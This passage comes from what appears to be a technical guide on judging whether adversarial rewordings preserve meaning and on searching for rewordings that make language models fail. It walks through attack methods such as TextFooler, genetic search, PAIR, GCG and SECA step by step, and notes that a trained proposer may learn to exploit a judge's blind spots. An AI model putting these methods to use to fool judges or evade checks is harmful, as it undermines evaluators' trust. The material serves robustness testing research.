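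Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a similarity-based judge that was already in use. The software compared a rewritten instruction with the original and was supposed to raise an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" scored 0.9608.

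A higher threshold would not have helped much, because edits that changed the meaning often scored higher than faithful rewrites. When Frias compared faithful rewrites with edits that changed a quantity, the rewrite scored higher in only 16% of comparisons in one set of texts and 7% in another. For edits involving negation, the figures were 43% and 44%. Like edit distance, the score mostly reflects how much the wording has changed, so a small edit that changes the meaning tends to score higher than a thorough rewrite that preserves it.

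The embeddings did contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared pairs with similar amounts of word overlap, the better models gave the higher score to the pair with the same meaning about 80% of the time. The model in the audited software was close to chance. Frias used only ten pairs of each type, labelled by one annotator, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

General benchmarks don't reveal this weakness. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a Qwen3 embedding model with 4 billion parameters scored 88.8 across ten similarity tasks and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.5. A tester couldn't tell from these scores how either model handles 24 = 3p.

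### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment classifier takes both texts as input and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. A two-way test runs the classifier in both directions and accepts x′ only if both results are positive. One direction isn't enough, because "A penguin crossed the ice" entails "A bird crossed the ice" but not the reverse.

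Strictly speaking, questions can't entail each other because they are neither true nor false, so a tester can compare the statements they contain instead. For example, "24 equals 2 times p" and "Doubling p gives 24" entail each other, but "24 equals 3 times p" doesn't entail either of them.

The classifier processes both texts twice for every candidate, about four times as much text as the embedding model processes for the candidate alone. This still takes little compute, and the output is closer to the yes-or-no relation that the test needs. But the classifier can miss kinds of change that were rare in its training data. Frias cites earlier work showing that standard collections of entailment examples contain so little negation that a model can score well on them without taking it into account.

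Frias also tried an entailment classifier in place of cosine similarity. It ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% of the time (95% confidence interval 36% to 71%) on a second set, written separately. A good result on one set may therefore not carry over to another, though the second set had only 40 pairs, too few to show that entailment classifiers are useless.

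Michail and colleagues used a two-way test for the opposite purpose, to confirm that their edits *had* changed the meaning. They discarded an edit if the classifier found entailment in both directions, or if the probability in either direction was above 0.8. When they inspected 200 of the remaining pairs from each of their three collections, at least 99% differed in meaning. That is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks, because they had designed every edit to change the meaning. We can't infer from it how often the classifier would accept a question whose meaning had changed.

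The cut-off also depends on which mistake matters more. Michail and colleagues wanted to exclude equivalent pairs, so they discarded any pair that looked even partly like entailment. Someone searching for faithful rewordings wants to exclude pairs that differ in meaning, so they should require a high probability of entailment in both directions.

### A language model with a rubric

A language model can judge whether two inputs mean the same by following a rubric, a set of instructions that defines equivalence and the possible verdicts. The rubric can be as short as "Do these questions ask for exactly the same information? Answer yes or no", or can describe several levels of similarity.

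The cost of each call depends on the model and the length of its reply. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for several models from 2024 and 2025. At those prices, a call with 400 tokens of input and 10 of output costs about $0.0001 with Llama 4 Maverick and $0.0014 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Having the model write 500 tokens of reasoning first adds between $0.0005 and $0.0075.

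Language models usually lower a similarity score for a negation, but the size of the drop varies between models. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) had seven models score the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. When the texts were a single sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven models lowered the score most for a negation, less for a changed name, and least for a swap between "and" and "or".

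These judges often give too much credit for a shared topic, and the rubric can encourage this. Aksoy and colleagues' main rubric rewarded shared subject matter. When they gave Gemma 4 a rubric based on equivalence instead, its average score for documents with one negated sentence fell from 81 to 64. The model still placed 75% of the documents with an "and"/"or" swap in the category for completely equivalent texts. Such a swap may hardly matter in a long article, but it can change the answer to a question.

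A change is also harder to detect in a longer text. When one sentence was negated in documents of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave 99% of pairs a similarity score of at least 90. Michail and colleagues saw a similar effect in embeddings, whose accuracy on one collection dropped by 16% from sentences to paragraphs. If only one sentence of a long prompt has changed, the judge should therefore compare the two versions of that sentence as well as the two whole prompts.

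### Human raters

People can understand both inputs and explain their objections, but they are slow and expensive. Herel and colleagues asked five people to rate, on a scale of 1 to 4, how strongly they agreed that the two inputs in each pair meant the same. They counted an average of at least 2.5 as a pass, which ruled out up to 70% of the attacks' apparent successes.

An average can hide a serious objection. Ratings of 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1 average 2.6, so the pair passes even though two of the five people strongly disagree. If those two noticed an ambiguity that the others missed, the pair should fail. The individual ratings are therefore worth reading, at least for pairs close to the cut-off.

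Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, paid online workers $0.13 per sentence, expecting each judgment to take about a minute. At that rate, five ratings per candidate would cost $0.65, or $6,500 for 10,000 candidates. The language models above could judge the same candidates for between about $1 and $14. People are too slow to rate every candidate during a search, so they usually check a sample or the final results.

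People also overlook changes. Aksoy and colleagues cite research in which listeners at first failed to notice that an inanimate object had replaced a story's main character. A rater who reads quickly could miss that a 2 has been changed to a 3. Raters would be less likely to make this mistake if they had to answer both questions before comparing them.

### Equivalence depends on the task

The earlier example of "why" and "wherefore" showed that a paraphrase can keep the meaning and still change the right answer. The same edit can also be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Romanou and colleagues inserted spaces into words, which rarely stops anyone from understanding a school question. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models copied the broken words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs failed even though their logic was right. This counts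 as a failure of the model if the tester expects it to repair such spellings, and as an unfair change to the input otherwise.

Whether two words mean the same also depends on the sentence. WordNet, a dictionary database that many attacks have used, lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which is right for "recommend caution" but not for "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee found that 75% of 26,600 word swaps by a WordNet-based attack used a synonym for the wrong sense of the word.

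Sounding natural is a separate requirement from keeping the same meaning. Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate film-review sentences from 1 (certainly written by a person) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Original sentences averaged 2.05. Sentences with deliberate misspellings averaged 2.55, although misspellings usually leave the meaning clear. TextFooler, which swaps words, averaged only 2.24, even though one of its edits turned "american teen comedies" into "usa childish comedies". Someone judging naturalness would therefore prefer the word swaps, while the misspellings would tend to do better on meaning.

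Automatic grammar checkers can miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which the checker LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. The checker then found an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. A search that relies on such a checker can therefore accept many ungrammatical inputs.

### Testing the judge before the search

A tester can find many of these faults by giving the judge pairs whose correct verdicts are already known. Frias's design varies meaning and wording independently. For the algebra question, it could look like this, with each entry paired with "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?":

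| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same question** | What is the value of p in 2p = 24? | Which number gives twenty-four when doubled? |
| **Different question** | What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | Which number gives twenty-four when tripled? |

A judge of meaning should accept pairs of inputs that mean the same and reject pairs that don't, however similar their wording. A judge that mostly measures wording will accept pairs with similar words and reject the rest. A test of judges therefore needs all four combinations of same or different meaning with similar or different words. When Frias used only different questions with similar words and equivalent questions with different words, the ranking was completely backwards in 13 of 18 tests, including tests of models that did fairly well on all four combinations. If a test used only equivalent questions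 with similar words and different questions with different words, a judge of wording would look perfect.

The test also needs enough pairs. A judge that correctly rejects all 10 pairs with different meanings in a test could still wrongly accept as many as 26% of such pairs in general, because a judge with that error rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it correctly rejects all of 100 such pairs, the upper limit falls to about 3%. These limits apply only to changes like those in the test, so the pairs should include changed numbers, negations, swapped roles and weakened requirements, such as "should" in place of "must".

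Someone other than the judge's designer should write some of the pairs. Frias tried to improve cosine similarity by combining it with a measure of word overlap. The combination's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on equivalent pairs and on different pairs) was 75% on the first set of texts but fell to 53% on the separately written set, hardly better than guessing.

**Agreement with people.** For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues checked two language-model judges against human annotators. GPT-5 judged whether word edits, such as typos and deleted words, had removed information needed to answer the question, and found that they had in only 5 of 2,400 questions. Three experts rated 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and edit type, and agreed with GPT-5 on 94%.

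The model flagged only 0.2% of the edited questions as damaged, but it disagreed with people 6% of the time. If the samples were similar, most of the disagreements must have been cases where people flagged a problem and the model didn't. A judge that approved every edit would have agreed with people about as often. The true share of damaged questions may therefore be closer to 6% than to 0.2%.

For paraphrases, GPT-4o wrote the new wordings and then rated them from 1 to 5. Its rating matched the rounded average of three human ratings 83% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more, was 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, so Romanou and colleagues added deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to check that raters used the whole scale. However, obviously poor paraphrases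 are easier to spot than an error like 24 = 3p. GPT-4o may also miss its own characteristic mistakes when it rates paraphrases it wrote.

Romanou and colleagues also cite an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between the original questions and versions edited in ways other than paraphrasing. This is weak evidence that the edits preserved meaning, because the opposites "withhold" and "administer" scored 0.9608 in Frias's audit, though with a different embedding model.

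**Stability under irrelevant changes.** Dev and colleagues' *Judge Reliability Harness* is software that tests judges that grade responses, but its method also suits equivalence judges. It rewrites a response so that the correct verdict is reversed, paraphrases the response, changes its length, or changes only its layout. It also submits the same response more than once. Dev and colleagues used it to test four models, mostly with ten examples per test.

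On one safety benchmark, the judges gave the reversed verdict for only 50% of the responses rewritten to require it. On a set of student essays, their scores matched the expected ones 35% of the time after one type of layout change and only 37.5% of the time when they scored unaltered essays again, so the layout probably explains little of the mismatch. As with the target model, the tester should run some pairs through the judge several times before interpreting the effect of any change. A result of 50% on ten examples is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

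Another easy check is to give the judge pairs of identical texts. When Aksoy and colleagues asked Gemma 4 for a direct score, it scored identical documents at 100 in more than 99% of cases. They also tried a method that seemed more objective, in which the model extracted facts from each document and a program counted the exact matches. With this method, identical documents averaged only 58, because the model often extracted the facts differently the second time.

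**Rewording the judge's instructions.** The sensitivity to grading instructions described earlier also affects judgments of equivalence. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* gave five models five wordings of each grading prompt, which human reviewers had checked for equivalence. One task was to rate from 1 to 5 how far two texts contained the same information. On this task, agreement between a model's verdicts under different wordings, again corrected for chance, averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-VL to 0.54 for GPT-4o. When the researchers repeated the same prompts unchanged, agreement across their tests was 0.89. People who followed the reworded instructions reached 0.80, so the rewordings themselves can explain only a small part of the models' inconsistency.

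Combining several wordings of the prompt improved agreement with human ratings. On the data for the equivalence task, the correlation was 0.42 for the original prompt, 0.54 for the average of all five wordings, and 0.63 when the researchers kept only the verdicts that more than half the wordings produced. They did not compare this with asking the same question five times, so some of the improvement may come from repetition. Five calls per candidate may be too many during a search, but they are practical for the few candidates that appear to change the target model's behaviour. If different wordings produce different verdicts on one of those, a person should look at it.

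## Setting the similarity threshold

A judge that returns a score needs a threshold, τ, the lowest score at which it admits a rewording. The right value depends on the judge. A cosine of 0.9 may be strict for one embedding model and lax for another, and Aksoy and colleagues warn that a language model's scores may depend on how its prompt defines similarity. If a new prompt lowered a pair's score from 75 to 65, a threshold of 70 would no longer admit the pair. Testers therefore set τ by comparing scores with people's judgments, and have to repeat the comparison whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

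### Reading a threshold off human ratings

The calibration takes five steps:

1. Run the search on some practice questions with a very low threshold, save the pairs it produces, and pick equal numbers from narrow bands of scores, such as 0.90 to 0.92 and 0.92 to 0.94.
2. Ask several people whether each change preserves the meaning, without showing them the scores.
3. Choose the rating that counts as acceptable and the share of pairs that must reach it, preferably before looking at the results.
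4. Set τ at the lowest score above which every band meets that standard.
5. Run the search on new questions with this τ, and ask people to rate a fresh sample of the pairs it admits.

The last step matters because a search keeps rewordings that pass the judge and change the answer, and these may preserve meaning less well than practice pairs with the same scores. The fresh sample also has to be fairly large. If people reject 5 pairs out of 100, the true share of bad pairs could still be as high as about 11%.

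The wording of the question can affect raters' scores. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. They instead asked raters how much they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Movie reviews altered by TextFooler, a word-swapping attack, averaged 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 5, equivalent to 0.59 on a scale of 0 to 1. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, had asked whether altered reviews were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the originals, and got an average of 0.91. The two studies used different raters and attacked different classifiers, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

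Averages can also hide bad pairs. If 80 pairs in a band are rated 4.6 and 20 are rated 1.6, the band averages 4.0 although a fifth of its pairs are unacceptable. The third step therefore sets a required share as well as a rating. Averaging all pairs above a candidate threshold causes a similar problem, because very close pairs can make up for poor ones just above the threshold.

A threshold that keeps most good pairs may still let in many bad ones. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared human ratings of altered French sentences with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short character sequences two texts share. Of the pairs that people rated 4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, 90% had a chrF above 78, so a threshold of 78 would keep most of the good pairs. But a tester worried about false equivalence needs to know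 what share of the pairs above 78 are good, which the 90% figure does not measure.

Sometimes no threshold will work, as with the invented cosine scores for the algebra question, so the tester should check that ratings rise with scores before choosing τ. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) compared automatic measures with an annotator's ratings of how strongly edits had changed questions and chains of reasoning. In one comparison, the annotator's ratings had a correlation of −0.06 with cosine distance and 0.89 with a language model's ratings. These cosine scores would have been useless for choosing a threshold, although the strength of an edit is not quite the same as a change in meaning.

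The practice pairs should include many poor paraphrases. In the paraphrases that Romanou and colleagues checked, nearly all the human ratings were 4 or 5, and the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ratings was only 0.45. When quality varies so little, a tester can't tell where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable pairs.

### Recalibrating TextFooler

In 2020, Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose new thresholds for the TextFooler attack. TextFooler deletes each word of a text in turn to find which words most affect a classifier's confidence. Starting with the most influential word, it then replaces words with near neighbours in an embedding until the classifier's label changes.

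They first showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping one for the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers into bands of cosine similarity 0.02 wide and used them to choose a minimum similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement. Keeping that threshold, they ran the attack with five minimum similarities between whole passages, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the changes preserved meaning. These 5,000 ratings would have cost $300 at the $0.06 they paid per rating.

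They also added a grammar checker and called the result TFAdjusted. The table compares it with the original attack, both run against BERT classifiers. IMDB and Yelp contain long reviews, the movie reviews are single sentences, and SNLI and MNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another. The last three rows show the results of removing one constraint at a time.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Movie reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
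|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Mean rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| …without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| …without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
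| …without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

On movie reviews, the adjustment raised the mean rating from 3.37 to 4.18 and cut the success rate from 86.6% to 10.6%. It also made altered reviews harder to tell from originals. People's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. But on Yelp the mean rating was still slightly below the target of 4, so a threshold may need checking on each kind of text.

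The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was 87.1%, slightly above the original attack's, even though the sentence threshold was still 0.98. One likely reason is that IMDB reviews average 215 words, so replacing one word may hardly affect the embedding of the whole text. Once the two similarity thresholds were in place, the grammar check made little difference to the success rate.

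Morris and colleagues concluded that models were fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The ratings support this only in part, because they cover only the changes that the new thresholds accepted. If the thresholds also rejected many faithful changes, the 10.6% success rate is an underestimate. The thresholds also accepted some doubtful swaps. For example, TFAdjusted changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", where TextFooler had changed them to "clever smithereens".

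More recent work also finds low success rates for word swaps, but higher ones for freer rewording. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tests whether rewording a question can make a model's answer unfaithful to a document in its prompt. A rewording counted as a success only if a language model judged that it and the original question entailed each other. Two methods that replace individual words succeeded on at most 27% of originally correct answers from five small open-weight models. A method that rewrites whole questions reached 70% for GPT-5 mini on questions about deliberately false documents. Attacks can therefore succeed often even under a strict test of meaning if the search has more ways to reword the input.

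### Comparing search methods under equal constraints

A weaker search method can look stronger if its similarity threshold is looser. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, by 99.7% to 97.0% on IMDB and by 95.8% to 70.0% on SNLI. But TextFooler accepted replacement words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. Morris and colleagues later ran both search methods on 1,000 movie reviews with the same constraints.

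| Search method | Success, TextFooler's constraints | Success, TFAdjusted's constraints | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (replaces one word at a time) | 91.1% | 10.6% | 77 and 27 |
| GeneticAttack (a genetic algorithm) | 95.0% | 12.0% | 3,226 and 4,432 |

This reversed the earlier ranking, more clearly under the loose constraints than under the strict ones. If we treat the runs as independent, GeneticAttack's 3.9-point lead under the loose constraints is more than three standard errors, but its 1.4-point lead under the strict ones is only about one. GeneticAttack also needed at least 40 times as many classifier calls. Changing the constraints moved both success rates by more than 80 points, far more than changing the search method did.

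The two tables give different success rates for TextFooler on movie reviews, 86.6% and 91.1%. The lower figure probably comes from Jin and colleagues' paper, where the attack cut BERT's accuracy on these reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, and (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0 = 86.6%. The IMDB and Yelp figures match that paper in the same way. The 91.1% probably comes from Morris and colleagues' own run. There are smaller discrepancies in TFAdjusted's mean rating on movie reviews, given as both 4.18 and 4.06, and its success rate on MNLI, given as both 14.8% and 14.3%. None of these discrepancies affects the conclusion, but the 4.5-point gap between the two TextFooler baselines is larger than either difference between the search methods.

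### What to report with a threshold

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the similarity threshold and the details of how the software applied it. TextAttack, an open-source library that includes a version of TextFooler, documents such details in its code. Jin and colleagues' paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but according to TextAttack's developers, the released TextFooler program used 0.5. The program also omitted a division by π when converting the angle between two sentence embeddings into a similarity score, so its nominal sentence threshold of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.84 on the intended scale.

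TextAttack's version checks a window of 15 words and skips texts shorter than that. SNLI's sentences average 8 words, so the check would skip most of them. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, removing the sentence-similarity threshold lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on movie reviews, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The skipped sentences may help explain the smaller change on SNLI. Jin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the embedding model is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts.

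The check also compares each new version with the previous version rather than the original, so small changes can add up. If two successive versions each have a cosine of 0.9 with the one before, the cosine between the last version and the original can be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. A report should therefore state the judge and its version, the formula for the score, the passages the judge compared, and any texts it skipped.

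The tester should also report success at several thresholds. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a study of attacks on models that describe images, offers a useful template. It plots the success rate at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for 19 models. Its threshold applies to the similarity between a model's descriptions of two images, but the same kind of plot works for the similarity of inputs. Let N be the number of questions that the model originally answered correctly. For each question i, let sᵢ be the highest similarity score of any rewording that made the model fail, or 0 if the search found none. Then

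ASR(τ) = (1/N) × the number of questions with sᵢ ≥ τ,

where ASR is the attack success rate. Here is an invented example with 200 questions, in which people also checked the closest failing rewording of each question.

| τ | Questions with sᵢ ≥ τ | Attack success rate | Share of these rewordings that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 120 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 90 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 50 | 25% | 80% |
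| 0.95 | 16 | 8% | 75% |

Lowering τ from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 70 apparent successes, but the number that people accepted rises only from 40 to 48. Reporting only the 60% figure would greatly exaggerate the model's brittleness. The share of acceptable rewordings also falls slightly at 0.95, possibly because near-copies such as 24 = 3p make up more of the closest pairs.

For this to work, the search has to continue after its first success, because a search that stops at a rewording with a score of 0.81 may miss another at 0.93. If the search does stop at its first success, the tester needs to repeat it at each threshold with the same limit on attempts. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which has a language model score similarity from 1 to 10, notes that a higher threshold makes it harder to find an acceptable rewording within a limited number of rounds. Part of the drop in success at high thresholds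 may therefore come from the search running out of attempts.

For search methods that generate thousands of candidates, Sharma and colleagues check only whether each candidate's cosine reaches τ, then apply the stricter two-way entailment test to the final rewording. This requires far fewer calls to a language model, but it means that lowering τ can reduce the final success rate. If a search stops at the first rewording that changes the answer, a low τ may let it stop at 24 = 3p. The entailment test then rejects that question, and the search never reaches a faithful rewording that would have counted. A report on such a search should give the success rate both before and after the final test.

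### Weighing the input's change against the output's

Michel and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by comparing how much the input and the output have changed. They studied machine translation, where an output can be partly right. Let s be the similarity between the original sentence and the altered one, and let t and t′ be the similarities of their translations to a correct reference translation. The relative damage to the output is

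d = (t − t′)/t if t′ < t, and 0 otherwise.

An attack succeeds if s + d > 1, or equivalently d > 1 − s, so the output must lose a larger share of its similarity than the input did. In one example, misspelling three words of a French sentence left an input similarity (s) of 0.81 and caused damage (d) of 0.84, so the total was 1.65 and the attack succeeded. Another attack left an input similarity of 0.54 and caused no damage, so it failed.

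Adding input similarity to damage changes which attacks look best. On one French-to-English system, unrestricted word replacement caused average damage of 0.256 with an average input similarity of 0.743, for a total of 0.999. Swapping letters within words caused slightly less damage, 0.236, but kept similarity at 0.866, for a total of 1.102. Letter-swapping was the only one of three methods whose average total exceeded 1 on every system tested.

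The criterion does not help when the behaviour is either present or absent. If a model goes from right to wrong, d is 1, so the attack succeeds at any similarity above 0, including the invented cosine of 0.97 for 24 = 3p. Michel and colleagues say that the success threshold needs adapting for such tasks. If a tester raises it from 1 to 1 + τ, the condition becomes s > τ, which is a fixed similarity threshold again.

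The criterion can still work with p(x), the probability of a correct answer. If a rewording lowers p(x) from 0.9 to 0.6, then d = 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33, and the rewording counts only if its similarity s is above 0.67. But adding s and d assumes that a loss of 0.1 in similarity matters as much as a 10% loss in accuracy. Michel and colleagues used the same measure, chrF, for inputs and outputs, whereas a cosine and a success rate have no common scale. It is therefore better to report s and d separately, as Michel and colleagues also recommend.

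### Severity bands

Another approach is to check meaning separately and then group the accepted inputs by how much their text has changed. *perturber* reports edit distance alongside a language model's verdicts on meaning, because a verdict that two nearly identical texts mean the same is weak evidence that a method of rewording preserves meaning. It found that cosine similarity mostly tracked the verdicts, while edit distance was almost unrelated to them and so added information.

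*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* turns this idea into five levels of severity. It starts from 100 school mathematics problems and makes seven kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant sentences. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of 5,673 candidates, or 79%. For most kinds of change, a program then measures severity as

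1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. The measured severity determines the level, whatever level the generator was aiming for. If the generator tries to make a level-3 paraphrase but changes the text only enough for level 2, the test counts it as level 2.

By this formula, 24 = 3p has a severity of only 0.03, so the separate check on meaning has to exclude it. That check is the weak point of the method because it relies on language models, and the paper leaves comparing them with human judgments to future work. Only 573 of the accepted tests are paraphrases. The rest include 389 questions that are deliberately unanswerable and 600 that add conflicting instructions.

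The paper summarises each model by its *collapse point*, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. o4-mini got 98% of the originals right, so it collapses when its accuracy falls below 78.4%. None of the four models collapsed on paraphrases at any level. The small model Phi-4 mini collapsed at level 2 on typing errors, and GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 on irrelevant sentences.

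Sorting changes into levels of increasing size shows whether larger changes cause more failures, which a single threshold would not show. But the limits for each level depend on the kind of change, so a level-3 paraphrase and a level-3 set of typing errors may differ greatly in size. A collapse point also depends on average accuracy, so a model could fail on a few paraphrases at every level without ever collapsing.

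### Thresholds that move or steer the search

Some methods use the similarity threshold, τ, to control the search. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), the search replaces words until a stand-in for the target model changes its label or the similarity falls to τ, then returns the current text. The similarity of the returned text can therefore be at or slightly below τ, whereas a filter would have removed any text below τ.

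Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, use the threshold to steer the search as well as to limit it. Their method replaces words in questions, and at the end of each clause it measures similarity and adjusts which words it can use. If similarity is below the threshold, it chooses closer replacements, and if similarity is above, it chooses more distant ones.

Lowering this threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 reduced the attack's success on school mathematics problems for all four models tested, including a fall from 90.9% to 54.5% for GPT-4. Every rewording that passes at 0.8 also passes at 0.3, so lowering the threshold could not reduce success if it were an ordinary filter on a complete search. The drop must come from how the threshold guided the search. The exact figures warrant some caution because GPT-4 answered only 27.5% of the original problems correctly,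 and the paper gives Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the originals as 12.5% in one table and 50% in another.

Two runs of such a method with the same nominal threshold may therefore try quite different rewordings, and a run at 0.8 differs from one at 0.3 in more than strictness. To compare runs, a tester can score every final rewording against its original question with one fixed judge and plot success against those scores. The runs also need the same limit on calls to the target model, because a search with more attempts is more likely to find a failure at any threshold.

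## Searching for inputs that change the behaviour

A tester could collect a few hundred rewordings of a question, try each one on the target model and keep those that make it fail. This works well if failures are common, but if they are rare, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next rewordings will usually need fewer queries. The information this search can use depends on how much access the tester has to the model.

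### Access and queries

Someone who has a model's parameters can compute gradients, which estimate how much replacing each token would raise the probability of a wrong answer. Someone who can see only the output probabilities has to try each candidate rewording, but can still detect small improvements. A rewording that raises the probability of a wrong answer from 1% to 5% is progress, even though the model still nearly always answers correctly. Someone who sees only the responses can't easily detect that change, and usually has another model grade the responses instead.

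Greedy word substitution, the method behind TextFooler, needs output probabilities to rank the words and choose their replacements. The algebra question has ten words and symbols. With eight possible replacements for each, the search takes at most 1 + 10 + 80 = 91 queries: one for the original, ten to delete each word in turn and 80 to try the replacements. It takes so few because it never revisits a choice, but this also means it can miss two replacements that cause a failure only in combination. It also can't produce "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", because it never changes the sentence's structure.

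A genetic search keeps a population of variants and combines them. If one variant replaces "value" with "amount" and another replaces "in" with "if", crossing them gives "What is the amount of p if 24 = 2p?". The search also creates variants through random changes, then keeps the highest-scoring variants for the next round. With 20 variants and 50 rounds, this takes 1,000 queries. In the comparison on movie reviews described earlier, a genetic search found slightly more failures than a greedy one but needed at least 40 times as many queries.

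A language model can rewrite the whole question at once. Most of its proposals are grammatical and many are faithful, so the search wastes fewer queries on nonsense, but the tester has to pay for the proposer and usually for a judge as well. Sharma and colleagues adapted one such method, PAIR, to question answering. A language model rewrites the question, sees how a judge scored the target's response, and tries again. Its reward is

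R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq),

where S_hall measures how unfaithful the response was, S_eq is 1 if a second judge accepts the rewording as equivalent and 0 if not, and λ is a large number. A rewording that changes the meaning therefore scores badly even if it produces a very wrong answer.

The table compares PAIR with GCG and SECA. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses gradients to replace one token at a time. The figures for GCG and PAIR use the settings from Sharma and colleagues' study, and the figure for SECA uses its original settings.

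| What the search uses | Method | How it changes the question | Most candidates per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | GCG | replaces single tokens | 6,400 |
| Output probabilities | SECA | rewrites the whole question | 270 |
| Responses only | PAIR | rewrites the whole question | 50 |

A proposer limits the search if its rewordings stay too close to the original. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge rewordings by several proposers. The judge accepted 98% of Qwen3-4B's rewordings as faithful, but only 3% scored above 0.9 on the paper's measure of variety. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 96% and 55%.

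Yu and colleagues then trained their own proposer, starting from the small model Qwen2.5-3B. At first they rewarded it for rewordings that were faithful and differed from one another. Later, they rewarded a rewording only if a question-answering model also answered it incorrectly. Most of the search therefore happens during training, and the finished proposer needs only a few attempts per question on a new target. However, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether rewordings kept the original meaning both in training and in the final test, so the proposer may have learned to change the meaning in ways that DeepSeek-V3 overlooks.

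### SECA step by step

Liang and colleagues designed SECA for multiple-choice questions. For each question, the search aims at one wrong option, y*, usually the one that the target model considers most likely. In the algebra example, the options are 4, 8, 12 and 24, and y* is 8. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with three copies of the original question, x₀, as the candidates.
2. Ask a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, for three rewordings of each candidate. The instructions vary at random, asking for example for a "nuanced restatement" or a "creative rewording", so that the proposals differ.
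3. Score each rewording x by log P(y* | x), the logarithm of the probability that the target model gives the wrong option.
4. Discard every rewording that scores no higher than the best one so far, and have a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, compare the rest with x₀.
5. Add the accepted rewordings to the candidates and keep the three with the highest scores.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 30 rounds and return the highest scorer.

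If the answer is a single letter, the score uses one probability. For a longer answer, it is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, each given the tokens before it. The search keeps three candidates so that it can continue from another if rewording the best one brings no improvement. With nine proposals a round, it tries up to 270 rewordings, which takes about two minutes per question.

The checker in step 4 returns 1 only if the new question meets five conditions. The new question and the original must entail each other. The new question must not add information beyond the original and its answer options, or leave out anything essential. It must also preserve the original's meaning and have the same correct answer.

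Scoring before checking saves calls to the more expensive model, but it also gives the checker a biased selection, because a search that rewards a particular wrong answer also rewards any change of meaning that makes that answer right. Suppose the proposer mistakenly writes 24 = 3p. The right answer to that question is 8, which is also y*, so this rewording will get an excellent score and go to the checker.

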